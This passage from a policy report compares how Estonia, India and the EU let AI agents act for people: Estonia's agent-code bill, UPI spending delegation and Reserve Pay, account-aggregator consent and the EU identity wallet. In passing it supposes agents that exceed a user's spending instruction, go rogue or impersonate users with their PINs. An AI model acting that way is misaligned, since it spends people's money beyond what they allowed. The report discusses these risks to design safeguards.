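By then the plan had shrunk. The earlier version let individuals and companies each register several agents. The new version would let only individuals register at first, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. A cautious start makes sense for something no country has tried. But it excludes companies such as the bakery, and business reporting is where Estonia's mandates are most developed and where automation would save the most work.

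"One agent each" could also mean two things. If it means one linked code that any of Alice's software can use, it matches what Kotka and Ilves wanted. If it means one registered program, Alice has to either choose between an agent for her taxes and one for her health records, or run both under a single registration and lose the ability to give them separate limits. People who want several agents would have a strong reason to run them all under one registration.

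The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November despite the objections, as Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reported the same day. According to the report, the code is meant to make clear whether a person or an agent acting for them did something, and to ensure that what agents do is safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, and critics called it a PR stunt. Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, gives the same approval date and adds that the bill amends the Public Information Act, which governs state databases. The data tracker bill amends the same Act, so the two bills are easy to confuse.

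After cabinet approval, the code must still pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, which can amend it before it becomes law.

### Does the code need a key?

The most serious criticism came from Cybernetica, the company that developed X-Road's early versions. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, said it could be dangerous if the state adopted it as written, and told ministries not to approve it. Cybernetica also makes the technology inside Smart-ID, so it has a commercial interest in strong login tools for agents, but few companies are better placed to judge the draft.

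Arne Ansper, its development manager, told ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both comparable to those of an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. He warned that overall security could fall if a user gave broad authority to an agent with weaker protection.

To file a false return as Kadri, a thief needs her card and her PIN. If an agent has the same permissions and logs in with a password stored in a settings file, the thief can steal that file instead. Kadri's card is as secure as before, but the safety of the bakery's tax account now depends on how well the file is protected.

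Vahtras replied that the codes wouldn't give AI agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is a big change from June, when the government promised "digital identities for AI agents" in a headline. It answers part of the objection, because a thief can't get in with a code that grants no access.

The weakness of this reply is that if the code is only a label, an agent working in Alice's browser can leave it off, and the tax board would see Alice, as it does today. Alice could also file a dishonest return herself and blame it on her agent. Estonia's data protection regulator has raised a similar doubt about what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. The bill's defenders therefore have to choose whether the code gives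 an agent access to services, in which case Ansper is right that it needs a strong key behind it, or only records what honest users choose to declare.

There is still a reasonable case for the label. A permission needs a code for both the giver and the receiver, so somebody must issue codes before anything else can work. A label also makes a well-behaved agent easier to supervise, and a small trial would show what fails. The risk is that the code looks official, so banks and agencies may start accepting it as proof before there is anything to back it up.

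It is hard to give an agent a key as strong as Kadri's. Her card is secure because using it requires both the chip, which she holds, and the PIN, which she remembers. If an agent stores a PIN, someone could steal it. The agent's key could be kept in protected hardware on its provider's servers, but the provider would then control a great many people's keys. Signing is harder still, because EU law expects a person's electronic signature to come from a key under that person's sole control. The simplest solution is for the agent to prepare the document and the person to sign it. EU law also lets companies use electronic seals, which their own systems can apply automatically. In this respect, it would have been easier to start with companies than with individuals.

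Some of the missing work is under way at the Estonian Information System Authority. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a project with a budget of one million euros that runs from May 2026 to April 2028. It leaves the question of how a person grants authority to the agent-code initiative and concentrates on the service at the other end, which has to check whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project separates three things:

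- reading information
- performing an action, such as submitting an application
- obtaining a person's approval or signature

Permission for one action shouldn't imply permission for the next. An agent allowed to fetch the bakery's tax balance would still need a separate right to file, and even with that right, Alice might still have to sign. The project will also test a complete service process, including the permission checks and the evidence of what the agent did. Its budget is small for work that eventually involves every public service. Its stated concern is that Estonia will depend on foreign proprietary systems if it doesn't build this layer itself.

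If parliament passes the bill in the coming months, people could hold agent codes more than a year before the project finishes working out how services should check them. The first thing to check in the bill is therefore what an agent must present to use its code, and the second is whether a service may accept the code before it can check the permissions attached to it. A clause delaying acceptance until those checks exist would remove much of the danger Ansper describes, but Estonia would lose its claim to be first.

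### When 750,000 cards failed

At the end of August 2017, a group of mostly Czech researchers told the authorities that the chip in Estonia's national ID cards produced weak keys.

The cards used RSA, a system in which the private key comes from two large secret prime numbers and the public key contains their product. It is safe as long as nobody can work backwards from the product to the primes. Nemec, Sys, Svenda and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon had taken a shortcut. Every prime *p* that it generated had the form

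*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed, public number, the product of the first few dozen or more primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and only *k* and *a* are random. For keys of the size on the Estonian cards, *M* was nearly as long as the prime itself, which left roughly 300 random bits in a number that should have had about a thousand. An older mathematical method can recover a prime once an attacker knows about half of it, and the known structure gave attackers enough information to use that method. The researchers estimated that breaking one such key would cost about 20,000 to 40,000 dollars in rented computing. An attacker needed only the public key, not the card.

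The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian cards, all issued since October 2014, in a country of 1.3 million people. A personal code may only identify someone, but anyone could use it to look up that person's public key in an open directory, and an attacker needed the public key to exploit the flaw. The authorities closed the directory.

The Estonian government announced the flaw in its ID cards on 5 September but let people keep using them, including to vote online in October's local elections, while engineers prepared a repair. It judged that exploiting the flaw was still expensive and that the country depended on the cards every day. That judgment changed once the researchers had published their method. From midnight on 3 November, the government suspended the certificates of all affected cards that hadn't been updated. Those cards still worked as physical identity documents, but their holders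 couldn't log in or sign with them.

The repair switched the chip to a second type of key that it already supported, based on elliptic curves, which the faulty library didn't affect. Cardholders with a card reader could update at home with software that replaced the keys and certificates. Others went to a police office. So many people tried at once that the update service struggled, and for the first days after the suspension the state gave priority to doctors and officials who needed the card for their work. Anyone who hadn't updated by the end of March 2018 lost the card's electronic functions. No thefts using the flaw are known.

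The damage stayed limited partly because Mobile-ID and Smart-ID didn't depend on the faulty chip, so many people had another way to log in. It mattered just as much that codes, keys and permissions were separate. An accountant who got new keys in November still had the same personal code, so the companies she worked for didn't have to grant her permissions again. If each permission had been a statement signed with its grantor's card, Estonia would have had to work out which ones it could still trust.

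The same reasoning suggests that an agent should have its own key, separate from those of the person it acts for. A fault in agents' keys would then stop the agents but leave people able to log in and do the job themselves. Repairs could be faster than in 2017, because an agent provider could replace its customers' agent keys overnight without anyone queuing at a police station. But one break-in at a large provider could compromise all its customers at once.

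The state would then need to suspend that provider's agents and leave the others running. In 2017 it could identify the faulty cards because it knew which chip each one had. A register of agent codes that recorded only the owner would not show which provider ran each agent, so the state would have to either suspend everyone's agents or wait for the provider to say whose were affected.

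## India: giving an agent a spending limit

India is starting with what an agent can spend, whereas Estonia is starting with the agent's identity. UPI, India's instant payment system, already lets one person spend from another's bank account up to a fixed sum, and lets a shop draw on money that a customer has set aside. Companies have begun connecting AI agents to both features. A spending limit is probably the easiest part of a mandate to enforce, because a bank only has to compare two numbers and doesn't need to know what the agent was trying to do.

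### One payment, from scan to receipt

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI under the supervision of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. UPI is built on an older service for instant transfers between banks, according to HSBC's *FAQs*. A single UPI app can reach a person's accounts at several banks.

Suppose Meera buys vegetables for 300 rupees.

1. She scans the shop's QR code with a UPI app on her phone. The code contains the shop's UPI address, so she never sees its account number.
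2. She checks the shop's name, types in the amount and enters her UPI PIN. The phone encrypts the PIN so that the app can't read it, and the app's partner bank sends the request to NPCI.
3. NPCI passes the request to Meera's bank, which checks the PIN and her balance and takes 300 rupees from her account.
4. NPCI tells the shop's bank to credit the shop.
5. Both sides get a confirmation, usually within seconds.

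The banks settle what they owe each other later, in batches. If the shop's bank has a fault, the money can take up to 48 hours to arrive, according to NPCI.

The PIN belongs to Meera's bank account, not to the app. She set it up once with her debit card details, though many banks also accept a check against Aadhaar, the national identity number. The bank treats the correct PIN, entered on her registered phone, as her consent.

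NPCI handles every payment, whereas the operator of Estonia's X-Road never carries the messages between agencies. If NPCI could recognise agents, it could stop a bad one at every bank in the country at once. It would also see what everyone's agents buy and from whom.

UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). That is about 824 million payments a day, averaging roughly 1,260 rupees (13 dollars) each. In the first half of the year, UPI accounted for 86.7% of the number of payments in India, so an agent that can't use UPI can't do much shopping there.

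AI agents get stuck at step 2 because UPI expects a person to approve each purchase. The Paypers reports that this had stopped agents from completing purchases on their own. Meera could tell the agent her PIN, but then her bank would mistake the agent for her, and the agent could spend far more than the price of some vegetables. UPI Circle and Reserve Pay avoid these problems in different ways.

### UPI Circle: an allowance for someone else

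NPCI launched UPI Circle in August 2024 to let people have a relative or an employee pay from their account. According to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), the account holder can link up to five "secondary users" and choose partial or full delegation for each. With partial delegation, the secondary user starts a payment and the account holder completes it with her PIN. With full delegation, the secondary user can pay without her approval, up to 5,000 rupees at a time and 15,000 a month. On BHIM, an app from an NPCI subsidiary, full delegation can last from one month to five years, according to Business Today's *BHIM introduces UPI Circle delegation for seniors, young users* (2025).

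The secondary user doesn't have to be human. Lawrbit's *What's New in UPI* lists UPI Circle's extension to connected devices and "software profiles", and *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) includes AI agents among possible secondary users. Meera could therefore add a shopping agent much as she would add her son. This is delegation in the strict sense, since the agent is a separate user and Meera can remove it without changing her PIN.

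A secondary user can accept delegation from only one account holder. That rule makes sense for a teenager but looks awkward for agents, because a company whose assistant serves a million households would need a million separate secondary users. The separation is probably a good thing, since the bank could then tell Meera's agent from her neighbour's. Each secondary user would also need a way to prove that it is the one paying. Meera's son has his own phone, but an agent would need a well-protected key, and Estonia hasn't solved that problem either.

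The allowance also renews every month, so an agent with full delegation for five years could spend 900,000 rupees in total without Meera entering her PIN again. A five-year delegation may suit an elderly parent, but an agent provider can change its model several times in one year. A government that lets agents use this tool should set a much shorter maximum term for them.

### Reserve Pay: money set aside for one shop

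With Reserve Pay, Meera gives the permission to a shop. She picks an amount and an end date and enters her PIN once, and her bank blocks the money. It stays in her account, but she can't spend it elsewhere. Each time she orders, the shop takes the exact price from the blocked sum without asking for the PIN. NPCI's *Brand Guideline* allows the money to come from a bank account, a credit card or a pre-approved credit line. A mistake on a credit line would leave Meera in debt, so it seems sensible not to let agents use borrowed money at first.

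The block can be at most 10,000 rupees and last at most 90 days, according to Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay*, a guide for merchants from an Indian payments company. *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index of the operator's rules, traces both limits to an October 2025 circular. Apetrei gave the same limits in September 2026, when 10,000 rupees was worth about 105 dollars. When the block ends, the bank releases any money left in it.

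Reserve Pay is still limited to certain merchant categories and payment apps. The *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* from Pine Labs, another payments company, list nine categories, including groceries, pharmacies and taxis. Tax payments aren't among them, so an agent couldn't use a block to pay its principal's tax bill. Paytm, Navi and BHIM support Reserve Pay, but Pine Labs lists PhonePe and Google Pay, which together handle more than 80% of UPI payments, as "coming soon".

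In October 2025 Razorpay announced a pilot of AI agent payments with NPCI and OpenAI, using both UPI Circle and Reserve Pay. The online grocer Bigbasket was among the first merchants. Electronic Payments International describes demonstrations in which people bought groceries and topped up a mobile plan by chatting with an AI assistant, which paid within a limit they had approved beforehand.

| | UPI Circle, full delegation | Reserve Pay |
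|---|---|---|
| Who gets the permission | A secondary user, possibly an agent | One merchant |
| Ceiling | 5,000 rupees a payment, 15,000 a month | 10,000 rupees in total |
| Longest duration | Five years (on BHIM) | 90 days |
| When the money runs out | The allowance renews next month | Meera must approve a new block |
| Can the bank tell that an agent is acting? | Yes, if the agent is listed as one | Not from the block itself |

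The last row shows a weakness in Reserve Pay. The block links Meera to a shop but doesn't identify who places the orders. If her agent orders forty kilos of onions, the bank sees only a grocer collecting money that Meera set aside for that grocer. The limit still protects her, but the record won't help anyone find out what went wrong. UPI Circle can identify the agent but lets it spend at more than one shop. A good scheme for agents would combine the two, letting a named agent draw on a fixed sum of blocked money.

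### A quarter's groceries

In *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, Seth (2026) imagines telling an agent to replace the usual household items and keep the weekly grocery bill below 2,000 rupees. Suppose Meera gives her agent this instruction and blocks the full 10,000 rupees with her grocer.

If the agent spends 2,000 a week, the block lasts

10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 weeks.

Meera's shopping costs 26,000 rupees over the 13 weeks of a quarter, so she needs three blocks, the last for only 6,000 rupees. She enters her PIN three times instead of thirteen. The 90-day limit doesn't affect her, but it would affect someone who spends less than about 780 rupees a week, because their 10,000 rupees would last longer than 90 days.

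A faulty agent can lose at most the money that is still blocked, which is 10,000 rupees on the day she approves the block, 8,000 after the first week's shopping, and 2,000 after the fourth. Her loss may be smaller, since she might return the goods. The agent can't create another block by itself unless it has her PIN.

The bank doesn't know about the 2,000-rupee weekly limit, which exists only in Meera's instruction to the agent. If the agent misreads the instruction, or decides to exceed the limit because rice is on sale, it can spend all 10,000 rupees on Monday and every payment will go through. The bank also doesn't check what the agent buys. Seth gives the example of an agent that orders a cheaper product than the usual one, which doesn't break any limit.

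Meera can lower the risk by blocking less money, but she then has to approve more often:

| Size of each block (rupees) | Weeks it lasts | PIN entries in 13 weeks | Most an agent could lose from one block (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 13 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 7 | 4,000 |
| 6,000 | 3 | 5 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 3 | 10,000 |

A block of 4,000 seems a reasonable choice for groceries. It cuts the approvals nearly in half and limits Meera's loss to two weeks' shopping if the agent fails. Raising the block from 6,000 to 10,000 saves her only two PIN entries a quarter, so the higher limits that some in the industry want would help less with groceries than with larger purchases. Apetrei reports that the cap and the 90-day period could both change for agents.

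The sum also assumes that the agent uses only one shop. According to Pine Labs, banks currently allow each customer a single block, which keeps the total at 10,000 rupees, but it expects them to relax this. *NPCI Circulars* describes the rule as one block per merchant. Under that rule, an agent that uses six shops could have 60,000 rupees to spend. Capping the total across all of a customer's blocks would fix this, and NPCI is well placed to enforce the cap because it sees every block.

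### Who can cancel a block

If the agent starts behaving oddly, Meera will want to cancel the block quickly. NPCI requires merchants to give customers a clearly marked way to change or cancel a block, and its guideline also shows screens for removing it in the UPI app. But Pine Labs tells its merchants that customers won't find a cancel option in the UPI app and have to ask the merchant to release the money.

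Pine Labs may be describing how the first apps worked before they added the option. The difference matters a lot for agents. A UPI app is a good place to cancel a block, because neither the shop nor the agent controls the app. A shop has less reason to cancel quickly, since it earns money from the orders. A good test of a scheme like this is to set up a block on a phone and time how long it takes to cancel it without the shop's help.

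Meera also has to notice the problem. NPCI requires a notification on her phone after each payment a shop takes from the block. UPI AutoPay, which handles subscriptions, generally warns customers before it charges them, but Pine Labs confirms that Reserve Pay doesn't need to. A warning before every 40-rupee purchase would be a nuisance, but for agents, a delay on unusually large debits would probably be worth the trouble, since an agent that goes wrong could empty a block in seconds.

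### P3P: approve once, then the agent pays

In June 2026 Pine Labs launched the Pine Labs Payments Protocol, or P3P, which connects agents to the existing UPI tools. ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) quotes the pitch for it: "The consumer authorises once, upfront." The agent can then browse, choose, negotiate and pay without her further involvement.

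The approval can be a Reserve Pay block or a One Time Mandate, a UPI permission for a single future payment. P3P also supports cards. A purchase then runs like this, based on the developer guide from Pine Labs:

1. The agent asks the merchant's server for something that costs money.
2. The server refuses with code 402, a long-neglected web status code that means "payment required", and states its terms.
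3. The agent's software uses the customer's approval to create a payment credential and sends the request again.
4. The merchant's side collects the money and returns the goods or service with a receipt.

Gullak, an app for saving in digital gold, was the first company to use it. Its users can have an agent buy gold when the price falls to a target they choose. The case for P3P is strongest here, because a person who has to find her phone and type a PIN may miss the price.

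The gold example also shows how little of the user's instruction the bank can check. If someone approves up to 5,000 rupees of gold on the condition that the price drops below a certain figure, the bank can enforce the amount, the merchant and the end date, but it doesn't check the gold price. If the agent reads a wrong price from a web page, the payment is still valid under UPI. Pine Labs leaves the agent's identity, permissions, spending controls and audit trail to Grantex, a separate platform, so P3P relies on a private company's software to keep the agent within any other limits.

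That may work well, but it means the merchant's payment company chose the system that supervises the customer's agent, and the launch announcement included no figures on how often agents buy the wrong thing. Pine Labs says users can change or revoke the approval at any time, according to Fintech News Singapore. This is hard to reconcile with Pine Labs' own advice on Reserve Pay unless the merchant always responds promptly.

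### The national protocol and its delay

NPCI wants a common system instead of separate private ones. On 1 September, Reuters' *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) described a planned Unified Agent Protocol (other outlets call it the Unified Agentic Protocol). The protocol would let agents make small payments without the customer approving each one. Apetrei adds that it would probably build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and that customers could set rules for when an agent may pay and how much.

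The identity check is new. Agents would register, and the system would verify them and check their authority to pay, but the money would still move through UPI. 商傳媒's *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (2026), a Taiwanese business report, says the register would record approved software and its operators, starting with small, frequent purchases and possibly extending later to cards and bill payments. It also warns that a register won't settle whether the user consented or who is liable for a mistake.

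If Meera's agent tried to pay 1,850 rupees under such a system, NPCI could check that the agent is on the register, that Meera has authorised it, and that the amount is within her limit. Her bank could then record that an agent made the payment, which would fill the gap in Reserve Pay. The protocol hasn't launched, so the details may well change.

NPCI had planned to launch the protocol on 10 September at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai, but late the evening before, it told the industry that the launch was off. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) based its account on five people who knew of the decision. They said NPCI was still waiting for the Reserve Bank clearance the protocol needs, and would spend a few months on the concerns before asking again. NPCI didn't answer the newspaper's questions.

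Those people described concerns about user protection, who would bear the loss if an agent goes rogue, and governance standards for a technology that is still changing. One of them also said that the current rules assume a human user. The Reserve Bank would need to define consent for cases where a program both starts and authorises a payment. This account is secondhand, and the Reserve Bank may have objections that nobody mentioned to a reporter.

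There is a good argument for waiting. If agents made 1% of UPI payments, they would make about 247 million a month, and an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 247,000 wrong payments a month. Most would be for small sums, but banks would have to sort out each complaint without settled rules. A national system is also harder to change once thousands of merchants have built on it.

People will use agents to make payments during the delay. P3P is already live, and there is no sign in the reports that the delay affects it. Meanwhile, private companies decide which agents are trustworthy and how to record what they do, and some users will give agents their PINs. The Reserve Bank could reduce these problems with a few interim rules for agents that use existing tools. For example, it could require a cancel button in every UPI app and a label on each payment that an agent started,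 neither of which needs a new protocol.

Nothing suggests that the Reserve Bank had cleared the protocol by early December, but a speech it published on 7 December gives some idea of what it wants. IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) summarises the speech, in which deputy governor Swaminathan J. asked whether a customer who has an AI assistant analyse her monthly spending has also authorised it to buy things. He also asked how a bank's monitoring could distinguish a payment the customer wanted from one that an agent made with her credentials against her wishes.

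His answer was that banks must be able to establish what an agent may do, enforce those boundaries, and let customers monitor, restrict or revoke its authority. He argued against resisting greater autonomy, but said banks "cannot delegate responsibility for the consequences". The report of the speech doesn't mention the protocol or give a date. Today's tools only partly meet these requirements. Reserve Pay enforces a spending limit well, but the bank can't learn from it what the agent may do, and customers may have trouble revoking the agent's authority.

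### Card networks and Google

Private payment schemes for agents differ in who sets the limit and who verifies the agent. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's signed instruction contains the limit, and the companies handling the payment must check the purchase against it. The protocol doesn't put one company in charge of deciding which agents are genuine, and Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance. The card networks do more of the checking. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from other bots. Mastercard's scheme replaces the card number with a separate token for each registered agent, and the cardholder can restrict that token. In both card schemes, the cardholder chooses the limit, the card system enforces it, and the network decides which agents can take part. NPCI has developed a similar protocol for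 RuPay, India's own card network, and would also decide which agents could use UPI if its register went ahead.

An agent that shops with a Visa card, a Mastercard and UPI might therefore have to pass three separate checks. 商傳媒 reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working on a shared "Know Your Agent" framework, which could let them recognise each other's approvals. India will have to decide whether to accept those approvals for UPI. Accepting them would give foreign agents quick access to UPI, but NPCI would then depend on competing card networks to judge which agents are safe.

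## Deciding which personal records an agent may read

Unlike a wrong payment, which a bank can refund, a record can't be taken back once an agent has read it, because the agent's provider may have kept a copy. Limiting how much an agent reads doesn't help much, since one page of a medical file can do more harm than a year of grocery receipts. A country therefore has to decide which records an agent may read before giving it access to any.

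India and the European Union have each built systems that release personal data with the person's agreement. India's systems mostly send whole records, on conditions the person approves. The European wallet lets people choose which facts to release. In both, a human is supposed to approve the release.

### Aadhaar and DigiLocker

To enrol in Aadhaar, a resident gives her name, address, date of birth and gender, and an operator photographs her and scans her ten fingerprints and both irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the system, compares the scans with those of everyone already enrolled so that nobody gets two numbers. It then issues her a random 12-digit number that, unlike an Estonian code, contains no information about her. By March 2026 it had issued more than 1.44 billion, according to Biometric Update's *India is leading example of digital infrastructure,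 IMF says*.

A service can check a person's identity by sending UIDAI their Aadhaar number with a fingerprint, an iris or face scan, or a one-time code that UIDAI has texted to their phone. UIDAI tells the service only whether they match. Aadhaar handled about 74 million authentications a day in 2024–25. Some fail because of worn fingerprints, and people can lose their rations as a result.

A bank that must identify its customers needs more than a yes-or-no answer, so it can ask for e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), in which UIDAI also sends the person's name, address, date of birth, gender and photo, signed by UIDAI. A 2018 Supreme Court ruling limited private companies' ability to demand Aadhaar. A person can also give out a virtual number, a 16-digit substitute for her permanent one that she can replace at any time. UIDAI can still trace it to her, and two banks can still match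 her records by name and date of birth, so the main benefit is that a leaked virtual number soon becomes useless.

The one-time code is the weak point when agents are involved, because an agent that can read Meera's text messages could complete an e-KYC by itself, and UIDAI would record that Meera had proved her identity. A fingerprint or face scan would require her to be there. It seems sensible to require a scan before any full identity release that an agent has started, with a human-staffed alternative for people whose scans fail.

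DigiLocker, the online document store, had 676 million users by March 2026. For most official documents it keeps a link to the issuer's own records, so a driving licence comes from the transport department with its signature. When a service asks for a document and the user agrees, the service usually gets the whole document, so someone who proves her age with a school certificate also reveals her marks. An agent with her DigiLocker login would have access to everything in her account, so it should get a token for one named document instead of the login.

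### Following one request for bank records

India has a more careful system for financial records. The Reserve Bank licenses companies called account aggregators to pass records between financial institutions when the customer agrees. If Meera wants to borrow 150,000 rupees for a scooter and the lender wants to see six months of her bank transactions, an account aggregator can pass them from her bank to the lender with her consent.

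1. The lender sends its request to Meera's aggregator, with proposed terms.
2. The aggregator's app shows her the terms. She logs in, picks the bank account, and approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, the aggregator writes the terms into a consent record, signs it, and sends it to the lender and the bank.
4. The lender asks for the transactions. The bank checks that the consent is genuine and active and that the request fits its terms.
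5. The bank encrypts the transactions and sends them to the aggregator, which passes them to the lender.

Meera's consent record might look like this:

| Field | Meera's terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess one loan application |
| Data | Transactions on one savings account |
| Period covered | 1 June to 30 November 2026 |
| Frequency | One request |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 |
| Storage | Lender may keep the data for three months |
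| Status | Active, until Meera withdraws it or it expires |

The period limits how far back the lender can look, the expiry date limits how long it can go on requesting records, and the storage term limits how long it may keep them.

The bank can enforce most of these terms by refusing a request that arrives late or covers too much. It can't enforce the purpose because it can't see what the lender does with the data. Withdrawal stops the next request, but the lender still has whatever the bank already sent, and Meera can't check that the lender deletes it. For a one-off request, withdrawal does almost nothing after step 5. It matters more when a lender monitors an account every month, though the loan contract may make withdrawing expensive.

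The aggregator can't read the transactions because the bank and the lender agree on a key that it never sees. In simplified form, they share two public numbers, *g* and *p*. The lender picks a secret number *a* and sends out *A* = *g*^*a* mod *p*. The bank picks a secret *b* and sends out *B* = *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both get the same key:

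*K* = *B*^*a* mod *p* = *A*^*b* mod *p*

The aggregator carries *A* and *B*, but nobody knows a practical way to work out *K* from those alone. The real system uses the same idea with elliptic curves. A known weakness is that an aggregator could swap *A* for its own value and trick the bank into encrypting for the aggregator. To rule that out, the bank must be able to check that *A* came from the lender. Otherwise the protection depends on the aggregator's honesty and its fear of losing its licence.

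The aggregator also knows that Meera is looking for a loan, from whom, and where she banks, and this information is commercially valuable even without any of her transactions.

An agent could be very useful at step 2 by explaining the terms, or by pointing out that the lender wants two years of data for a small loan. It wouldn't need to see any transactions to do this. Only firms that a financial regulator supervises can receive records through an aggregator, so a general AI company couldn't collect them directly. But Meera can download her statement and upload it to a chatbot, or let a browser agent fetch it, and then none of the terms in the consent record apply.

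### How the European wallet releases one fact

A wallet credential contains a set of separate facts. For each one, the issuer picks a random value *s* and computes a hash, a short code that nobody can practically reverse:

*h* = *H*(*s*, "over 18", "yes")

The issuer signs a list of hashes, each computed from one fact about Alice and a random value. When a shop needs to know that Alice is over 18, her phone sends the signed list, that one fact and its random value. The shop recomputes the hash and finds it in the list, so it knows the issuer vouched for the fact. It can't learn Alice's other facts from the remaining hashes.

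With this method, the wallet can release only facts that somebody has already issued. Alice can prove that she earns more than 2,000 euros a month only if, say, the tax office has issued that statement as a separate fact. Otherwise she has to reveal her actual income.

Under the wallet's technical requirements, *Annex 2 high level requirements*, the wallet must show the user who is requesting data and what data they want, and must release nothing until the user authorises it. An EU rule published on EUR-Lex also bars a wallet from performing its main functions until it has authenticated its user. An agent can therefore prepare a request, but it can't operate the wallet in the background unless the user gives it their PIN, in which case the agent is impersonating the user.

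### Registering the services that ask

Services that request data from identity wallets, known as relying parties, must register. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025), which applies from 24 December 2026, requires each member state to keep a public register of relying parties and the data they intend to request. A registered service gets a certificate that identifies it to wallets. It may not request data beyond its register entry, and a registrar can suspend it for doing so. After a suspension, the registrar must tell the certificate's issuer within 24 hours, and the issuer must revoke the certificate without undue delay.

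The system has two weaknesses. A second certificate, which lists the data a service may request, is optional for each country. Where a country doesn't use it, a wallet would have to check the register to catch a service that asks for too much. For this reason, the APTITUDE Consortium's *Implementation Profiles for the Trust Framework*, from one of the wallet pilots, bases its check on the signed register and uses the certificate as an extra. Also, registrars check whether an application is accurate, which is easier than checking whether the service needs the data. A lender could therefore register to request more data than it needs. The registrar can later suspend a service that hasn't kept its requests to the minimum, but only if somebody notices.

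An agent provider that wanted to receive data directly from wallets would presumably have to register too. A general assistant might need almost any fact about a person, so its provider would be tempted to register for all of them. Registrars could require a separate entry for each kind of task, which would give the public a list of what each provider's agents may read.

### Rules against tracking

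EU law forbids issuers and others from obtaining data that lets them track or link a person's use of the wallet, unless she authorises it. It also bars the wallet provider from collecting information about her use that it doesn't need to run the wallet. The technology provides only part of the protection these rules require.

If Alice shows the same credential to a bar and a clinic, both receive the same list of hashes and the same signature, and could link her visits by comparing records. The usual remedy is to issue many copies of a credential, each with fresh random values, and use each copy once. *A cryptographer's feedback on the European Digital Identity Framework*, by Partisia, a company that sells cryptographic systems, accepts that this works against services that compare records. It notes, however, that an issuer who colludes with a service can still trace every use, because the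 issuer knows which copy it gave to whom.

Newer kinds of signature would fix this by letting the phone produce a new proof each time that can't be linked to the others. Partisia's cryptographer guesses that the Commission left them out partly because the wallet has to meet the highest EU assurance level for identity. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, devotes part of a report to the case for unlinkable credentials (EDPS (2025)).

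*eIDAS* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights group epicenter.works, argued in March that the latest drafts left serious privacy gaps open and added sensitive biometric information to the minimum data set. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported in September that digital rights groups feared the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. But in its April comments, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) welcomed a new draft article that would oblige services to accept certain ways of logging in under a pseudonym. Services already can't refuse a pseudonym where the law doesn't require them to identify the user.

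Agents can weaken both protections. An agent that proves Alice's age two hundred times a week will quickly use up single-use copies, so the wallet must either reuse some or keep asking the issuer for more. Her agent provider also sees her visits to both the bar and the clinic, whatever signatures the wallet uses. The tracking rules above were not written with agent providers in mind.

### How many wallets are ready

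The number of wallets delivered doesn't seem to have changed much since September, when Euronews counted three. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a vendor's tracker, still listed three in production on 26 October, with eight in public pilots and 22 in closed ones. It covers 37 jurisdictions, including Norway and Switzerland, so the pilots aren't all in the EU. Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027, nine days after the deadline. Sweden planned only to put a first version on a test platform in December.

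Even "three" may be too high. The tracker lists Denmark's app as live or pending, and the app doesn't yet offer all the wallet's functions. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as finding that no country had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026. Daily Baltic reported on 2 December that the Commission was still developing the certification requirements, and that the launch was now likely in the first half of 2027. An official assessment from the Council of the EU is more positive, citing "significant progress" and pilots involving more than 300 organisations, but it covers work still under way.

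Banks and other large private services that must use strong authentication have longer. Under the wallet regulation on EUR-Lex, they have 36 months from the entry into force of the implementing acts to start accepting the wallet, and they must accept it only if the customer asks to use it. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), dates the first of those acts to December 2024, which puts the deadline around the end of 2027. A country copying the design should therefore treat the European wallet as a well-specified plan with very little evidence from daily use.

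### One loan application, two ways

Suppose Alice applies for the same scooter loan as Meera, but in Europe in 2028, when Alice's bank accepts the wallet. An agent has compared lenders and filled in the form for each of them. The lender needs to know who the applicant is, where she lives and whether she can repay.

Meera's lender gets her identity through e-KYC and her transactions through the aggregator. If she pays by UPI twice a day, six months of records include 366 payments, each with a payee, so the lender can see what she paid her pharmacy, her temple and her brother. Alice's wallet sends her name, date of birth, address and, if the tax office has issued it, proof that she earns enough.

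| Who | India | European wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Identity details and photo, 366 transactions, the consent record | Name, date of birth, address, one fact about income |
| Agent provider, if the agent only prepares the form | Loan amount, offers, whatever Meera told it | Loan amount, offers, whatever Alice told it |
| Agent provider, if the agent reads the records | All the transactions too | The identity details and the income fact |
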